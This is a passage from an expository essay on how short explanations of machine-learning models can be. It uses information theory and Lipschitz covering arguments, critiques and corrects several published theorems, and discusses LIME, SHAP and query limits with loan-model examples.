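where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The reason is that someone who can calculate the probabilities needs only $-\log_2 Q(y|x)$ more bits to pick out y. The explanation and those bits together amount to a program for y, and no program for y is shorter than the shortest one.

For example, suppose the right answer to a question takes 3,000 bits to produce, and a good model gives it a probability of $2^{-500}$. An exact explanation of the model's behaviour on that one question needs nearly 2,500 bits, apart from the constant. A worse model that gives the answer a probability of $2^{-2{,}900}$ could have a much shorter explanation.

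Suzuki and Wang conclude that on complex tasks people have to give up good performance, short explanations or complete faithfulness. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, and they want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This is sound advice about exact explanations, but the explanations people use have a small error, and Suzuki and Wang leave those to future work.

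### Arbitrary yes/no rules

A model with no pattern is hard to explain even approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the $2^n$ combinations of n yes/no features and uses the table of results as the model. Rao's Theorem 2.21 states that, with high probability, every explanation of up to about $2^n-n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the table.

The theorem can't be right, because a simple explanation does better. It stores three quarters of the table and uses one more bit to record which answer is more common in the rest. Guessing that answer is wrong for at most half of the remaining quarter, so the error is at most one eighth. With 20 features, this explanation takes about 786,000 bits, but the theorem implies an error of at least a quarter for any explanation of up to about 1,048,500 bits.

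The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao first shows that any one explanation matches at least three quarters of the random table with probability at most $e^{-2^n/8}$, which is about $2^{-0.18\times 2^n}$. Multiplying this by the number of explanations, $2^{k+1}$, gives an upper bound on the chance that any of them matches that well. The bound is tiny if k is below about $0.18\times2^n$, but Rao applies it to values of k up to nearly $2^n$, where it is enormous.

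The corrected theorem is still strong. With 20 features, any explanation of up to about 189,000 bits, or 63 pages, leaves an error of at least 25% for nearly every arbitrary rule. Shannon's formula for yes/no sources gives almost the same length for a 25% error, at 0.189 bits per case or 198,000 bits in total.

### Smooth functions

Many models give a score instead of a yes or no, and similar applicants usually get similar scores. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Rao's Theorem 3.4 states that for any L-Lipschitz function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, every explanation of up to k bits has a worst-case error of at least some constant times

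$$L\cdot 2^{-k/d}$$

A model that gives every applicant a score of 0.5 is a counterexample. It is 1-Lipschitz, since its output never changes, and "always 0.5" explains it exactly. The proof treats L as the function's actual rate of change, but L is only an upper bound on that rate. The proof also assumes that an explanation of k bits gives at most $2^{k+1}$ different outputs, but the short program "return the first input" can give infinitely many.

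A correct version has to be about the worst function in the class. Mathematicians study this using *metric entropy*, the logarithm of the size of the smallest collection of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them. *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (Dutta, 2018) credits the concept to Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov. If the smallest collection has more members than there are explanations of up to k bits, then some function in the class has no explanation of that length with an error of ε or less.

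A simple construction gives a lower bound on this entropy. With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, we can divide each input's range into four equal parts, which makes $4^d$ cells, and put either a bump 0.125 high or a dent 0.125 deep at the centre of each cell. The centre is 0.125 from the nearest wall, so the slope is 1, as allowed. Two functions with different patterns differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are $2^{4^d}$ patterns, and each needs its own explanation, so at least one explanation needs $4^d$ bits or more.

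With ten inputs, that is about a million bits, whereas recording one input point to the nearest tenth in each dimension takes only 33. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) draws the same contrast between simple sets, whose entropy grows in proportion to the dimension, and Lipschitz functions, whose entropy grows exponentially. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) proves more generally that Lipschitz functions have exponentially more entropy than the inputs they act on.

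For the worst function, the error falls in proportion to $L/k^{1/d}$ at best, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many bits. With ten inputs, that is 1,024 times as many, whereas Rao's formula would allow the error to halve with ten extra bits. The published theorem is therefore wrong to cover every function, and it greatly understates how hard the worst functions are to explain.

Rao's Theorem 3.2 gives a sound upper limit. The proof divides the inputs into a grid of cubes and stores the function's value at the centre of each. With m divisions per input, no point is more than $\sqrt d/(2m)$ from the centre of its cube, so the error is at most $L\sqrt d/(2m)$. The table shows how many cubes this takes for L = 1 and an error of 0.1, along with the lower limit from the bumps and dents.

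| Inputs | Divisions per input | Cubes to store | Bits the worst function needs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 | 64 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 16 | about $10^{12}$ | 1,048,576 |

Each cube's value also takes a few bits to store, and rounding those values requires a slightly finer grid. The two limits are far apart, but both grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Neither limit applies to a model with more structure than smoothness. For example, a model that adds up ten inputs with fixed weights can be explained exactly by listing the ten weights.

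### What fits on one page

A page of 500 words holds about 3,000 bits. Reproducing unrelated, evenly split yes/no decisions with a 10% error rate takes 0.531 bits per decision, so one page can cover at most about 5,650 decisions. The table applies this limit to models that follow an arbitrary rule on yes/no features.

| Features | Combinations | Bits needed for 10% error | Least error with one page |
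|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,048 | 1,087 | 0% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,175 | 5% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 4,350 | 16% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 8,700 | 25% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 557,000 | 47% |

At 10% error, the page has room for an arbitrary rule on 12 features but not on 13. Each explanation is within 10% of at most about $2^{3{,}842}$ of the $2^{8{,}192}$ possible 13-feature rules, so all explanations of up to 3,000 bits together cover at most $2^{6{,}843}$ of them, or about one in $2^{1{,}349}$.

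These figures are for an ideal reader who shares an enormous codebook with the writer. Without a codebook, the writer could list 80% of the decisions and let the reader guess the more common answer for the rest. For 12 features, that list takes 3,277 bits, which is already too many. The figures also ignore the bits used up by the choice of wording, and no loan officer could learn 4,096 unrelated decisions from a page. The human limit for arbitrary rules is therefore lower, perhaps much lower.

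### Why trained models are different

It may be possible to explain a bank's model in a page even if it uses hundreds of features, because nobody could train a useful model on an arbitrary rule. Someone who had seen 8,000 of the 8,192 decisions of a random rule with 13 yes-or-no features would know nothing about the other 192. A model that is usually right about applicants it has never seen must have found a pattern that holds across many of them, and patterns make short descriptions possible.

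The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to how long its description has to be. Rao shows that a network's weights and biases, together with a description of its architecture, give an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity, since anyone could write them all out. They don't give a lower limit. A network with a billion weights that are all zero has a very short description. (Rao later treats the limit as if it worked in both directions, which this network contradicts.)

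Training can give a smaller upper limit on a network's Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a network has a million 16-bit parameters and learned from 10,000 past applications, each with 20 yes/no answers and a decision. The parameters take up 16 million bits, but the training data take up only 210,000. Someone with the data and the training program, including the starting value of its random number generator, could rebuild the network exactly. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most 210,000 bits plus the length of the program.

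The size of the weights may be more relevant than their number. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects the smallest total weight with which a network can produce a behaviour to the length of the shortest program for it. In its construction, part of a network writes a stored program into the context, and machinery that is the same for every behaviour then decodes and runs it, so only the stored program varies in length.

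A particular model may still have no short explanation. Chatbots can state many facts that don't follow from one another. If a chatbot could answer a million unrelated questions and each answer took 10 bits to specify (the numbers are invented), an explanation that let people predict all its answers would fill more than 3,000 pages. Readers who already knew most of the facts would need a much shorter one, but no general principle could replace the facts they didn't know.

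### Counting everything a reader needs

Explanations often look shorter than they are because the visible part depends on something else. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proves a limit on how short an explanation can be when everything it depends on is counted. The explanation must accept inputs and produce outputs, and people must be able to check it without access to the original model. Its length includes any decoder, any rule for deciding which part of the explanation applies, any list of corrections and any certificate needed for checking.

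The behaviour to be explained is a finite record of inputs and outputs. The paper proves that anyone could turn an exact, checkable package into a program that reproduces this record. Apart from constant overheads, the package therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour. In experiments on various models, restoring the omitted parts made explanations much longer than they had appeared.

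For an arbitrary rule on 12 features, an explanation with a 10% error takes 2,175 bits. To make it exact, the writer has to say which of the 4,096 predictions are wrong, and identifying that 10% takes about 1,921 bits. The total is 4,096 bits, the length of the full table, so for a rule without any pattern, correcting an approximate explanation takes as many bits as writing out the table.

With the model that had 1,000 exceptions, by contrast, corrections make up almost the entire package. Whether the short rule is a good explanation depends on whether the reader needs those corrections. A loan officer who wants to predict most decisions doesn't, but an auditor who has to certify every decision does. The paper's limit applies to the auditor. The paper also advises researchers to report the length of the whole package, not just the part they show to readers, which is useful for both.

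### When an explanation rules nothing out

Most explanations people receive are local, meaning they concern a single decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what such an explanation adds to the decision itself. They start with all the functions that the reader thinks the model could be. Learning the decision for one applicant rules out the functions that would give a different decision, and the explanation rules out those that would come with a different explanation. They call an explanation *informative* if, at least some of the time, it further narrows the possible decisions on a random sample of other applicants.

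This requirement is very weak, since an explanation meets it by ruling out a single pattern of decisions in a tiny neighbourhood. Yet several popular methods fail to meet it when the model could be any function in a rich class. One of them is SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
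| Gradient at the input | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The gradient is bounded and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| A rule that holds for most cases it covers, as in Anchor | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Some input with the opposite decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth is limited, or no closer input has the opposite decision |

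The proofs all start with an arbitrary function that gives the right decision for the applicant and an arbitrary finite sample of other applicants. If the class of functions is rich enough, one can change the function on a very small part of the input space so that it yields the required explanation but makes the same decisions on the sample. The explanation therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of decisions on the sample. The same method works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't help, except in some cases where the rules overlap.

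Günther and colleagues propose fixing this by telling readers more about the model, such as how quickly its output can change. In coding terms, the explanation becomes useful once the reader has suitable side information. If readers know that the model is exactly linear, they can work out every other prediction from the gradient and one prediction. But if they know only that it is very close to linear, the gradient rules nothing out, because tiny wiggles in the function can give it any slope at a single point.

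Their definition of "uninformative", though, considers only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Suppose a rule says that the model refuses 95% of applicants with high debts. The model could still make any combination of decisions about any ten of these applicants, so the rule counts as uninformative for deep trees. But an officer who predicts refusal for all applicants with high debts will be wrong about only 5% of them, however strange the model is, so the rule is an excellent explanation when measured by average error. A single gradient doesn't guarantee a low average error. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only probable to future research, and their results cover tables of data, not text or language models.

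### Finding an explanation by masking

A short, accurate explanation may exist even if no one can find it. LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP look for important features by hiding random parts of an input and recording the model's output. *The Query Channel* treats each trial as one use of a noisy communication channel, with the explanation as the unknown message.

If k out of d features matter and every choice is equally likely, naming them takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits. Each trial supplies only a limited amount of information, C bits at most. Reliable identification therefore needs at least

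$$T=\frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom dk$$

trials. If the number of bits needed per trial stays above C, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 as the problem and the number of trials grow. This holds for any method of analysis, and even if each trial depends on the results of earlier ones.

For a model that only answers yes or no, C is at most 1 bit per trial. Finding the 5 features that matter out of 100 takes 26.2 bits, so it needs at least 27 trials. Estimating a weight for all 100 features, each with 100 possible values, takes 664.4 bits, so it needs at least 665 trials. This is one reason LIME, which looks for a few important features, can work with fewer trials than KernelSHAP, which estimates weights for all of them.

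The paper tested these limits with 12 features, of which 2 mattered, so the message was 6 bits long. A method that tried every possible pair began to succeed at about the number of trials the theory predicts. LIME's type of regression needed more trials, and KernelSHAP's needed the most.

A second test used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple artificial model that summed the brightness of the face and added some noise. The method divided the picture into regions and hid some of them in each of 300 trials. The resulting heatmap highlighted the face when there were far fewer than 150 regions, but it deteriorated with more regions and was close to useless at around 300. More detail made the explanation worse because the method had to estimate more unknowns from the same number of trials.

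The general limit is less firm for real models. If a model's outputs are precise numbers without randomness, a single trial could in principle reveal a lot. The paper treats the parts of the model that don't fit a simple sum as if they were random noise, which it says gives the lowest value C could have, so a clever method might extract more information. But the limit does hold for models with noisy or yes/no outputs, and it applies even before anyone reads the explanation.

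### Explaining fewer inputs

The simplest way round these limits is to explain the model on fewer inputs. If only 3,000 of the 8,192 combinations of 13 features ever occur among applicants, describing the model with 10% error takes 1,593 bits instead of 4,350, and the rule now fits on a page. The reader doesn't have to know which combinations occur, because an ideal writer picks a codebook entry that predicts the model correctly on 90% of those combinations and ignores what it implies for the rest.

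Rao proves a similar result for smooth functions when the data fill only part of the input space. If applications have 1,000 features but vary in only 10 independent ways, the number of cubes grows with the tenth power of the accuracy instead of the thousandth. That means far fewer cubes, but the grid for ten inputs still had $10^{12}$. Reducing the number of dimensions makes the problem manageable only if few remain or the model has further structure.

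The saving also depends on the inputs staying the same. An explanation that covers this year's applicants may be wrong about half of the combinations that first appear next year, because the writer never checked it against them.

### Tolerating more errors

Allowing more errors helps surprisingly little with arbitrary rules. The table shows how many unrelated decisions a 3,000-bit page can cover.

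| Errors allowed | Decisions covered | Largest number of features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 11 |
| 10% | 5,650 | 12 |
| 20% | 10,800 | 13 |
| 30% | 25,300 | 14 |
| 40% | 103,000 | 16 |

Raising the allowed error rate from 10% to 40%, which is not much better than tossing a coin, lets a human-sized explanation cover only four more features. Each new feature doubles the number of combinations, so a few more features use up the length saved by allowing more errors.

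Allowing some error shortens explanations much more for models with structure. In the example with 1,000 exceptions, allowing a 0.1% error removed nearly all of the explanation. Measuring the average error instead of the worst can also help. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) shows that the entropy of Lipschitz functions then grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, for certain common distributions and a fixed error. The growth can still be steep. When each input has a standard deviation of 1, the upper limit for an error of 0.5 grows with roughly the 64th power of the number of inputs.

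Explanations of single decisions show the same benefit. Suppose a model refuses applicants who have high debts and at least 35 unfavourable answers to 100 other questions. If the other answers are like coin tosses, applicants with high debts are refused 99.9% of the time. An explanation that guarantees the refusal has to list 36 features, but one that lists only high debts is almost enough. *Provably Efficient Succinct and Precise Explanations*, a 2021 paper by another group, also notes that accepting a 1% error can reduce an explanation to a single feature. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) acknowledges that exact explanations of this kind can be much too large for people to understand, and describes methods that instead keep the chance of a different decision below a chosen threshold.

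### Explaining one region at a time

Another option is to explain the model only near a particular input. Rao states that for an L-Lipschitz function, an explanation that holds within a distance r of an input needs only about $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits, regardless of the number of input variables, d. This is right if r is at most δ/L, because the function then changes by no more than δ and a single number describes it. For larger regions, the proof divides the region into about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ smaller ones and describes a program that finds the right one and returns its value, but it leaves out the bits needed to store those values. With ten input variables and a region three times as wide as one number can cover, there are roughly 59,000 values to store.

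Fixing three of the arbitrary rule's 13 features leaves a region of 1,024 combinations. Explaining the rule there with a 10% error takes 544 bits, plus 11 to specify the three features and their values. An officer who deals only with that region therefore needs less than a fifth of a page. The bank still needs 4,350 bits to cover all eight regions, so dividing up the explanation saves reading only for people who need just one part of it.

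Here the region took only 11 bits to describe, but other regions can take many more. Suppose an explanation says "the model refuses everyone in group A", where group A is defined as everyone the model refuses. This is exact and very short, but using it requires the whole model to know who is in group A. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. A bank might issue 50 short explanations, each accurate for one type of customer, without saying how to tell an applicant's type. The rule for sorting applicants is then part of the explanation, and it may be the longest part.

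### Letting the reader ask questions

An officer who could consult the model would not need a general explanation of it. She could get its decision on each applicant in one bit. If she sees 100 applicants a month, she needs 100 bits a month, compared with 4,350 for a description of the whole 13-feature rule, which also covers decisions she never has to predict.

The counting argument still applies when she can ask questions, if she wants to predict decisions she hasn't asked about. There are at most $2^q$ possible sequences of q yes/no answers, so they can lead her to at most $2^q$ different sets of predictions. To predict an arbitrary 13-feature rule with at most 10% errors, she would still need about 4,350 answers. If she could ask only about individual applicants, she would need about 6,550, because she would have to check 80% of the combinations and guess the rest.

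When the model's behaviour follows a pattern, the officer can find it quickly by asking well-chosen questions. Suppose she knows that the model refuses everyone whose debts exceed some limit, and that there are 1,024 possible limits. She can ask about the middle one, discard half the possibilities and repeat, which takes ten questions. A written explanation could also give her the limit in ten bits, but its writer would have to know that the limit was all she lacked. Another officer might know the limit but be wrong about how the model treats the self-employed. A page written for both officers has to include everything either might lack, while an officer who asks questions can skip what she already knows.
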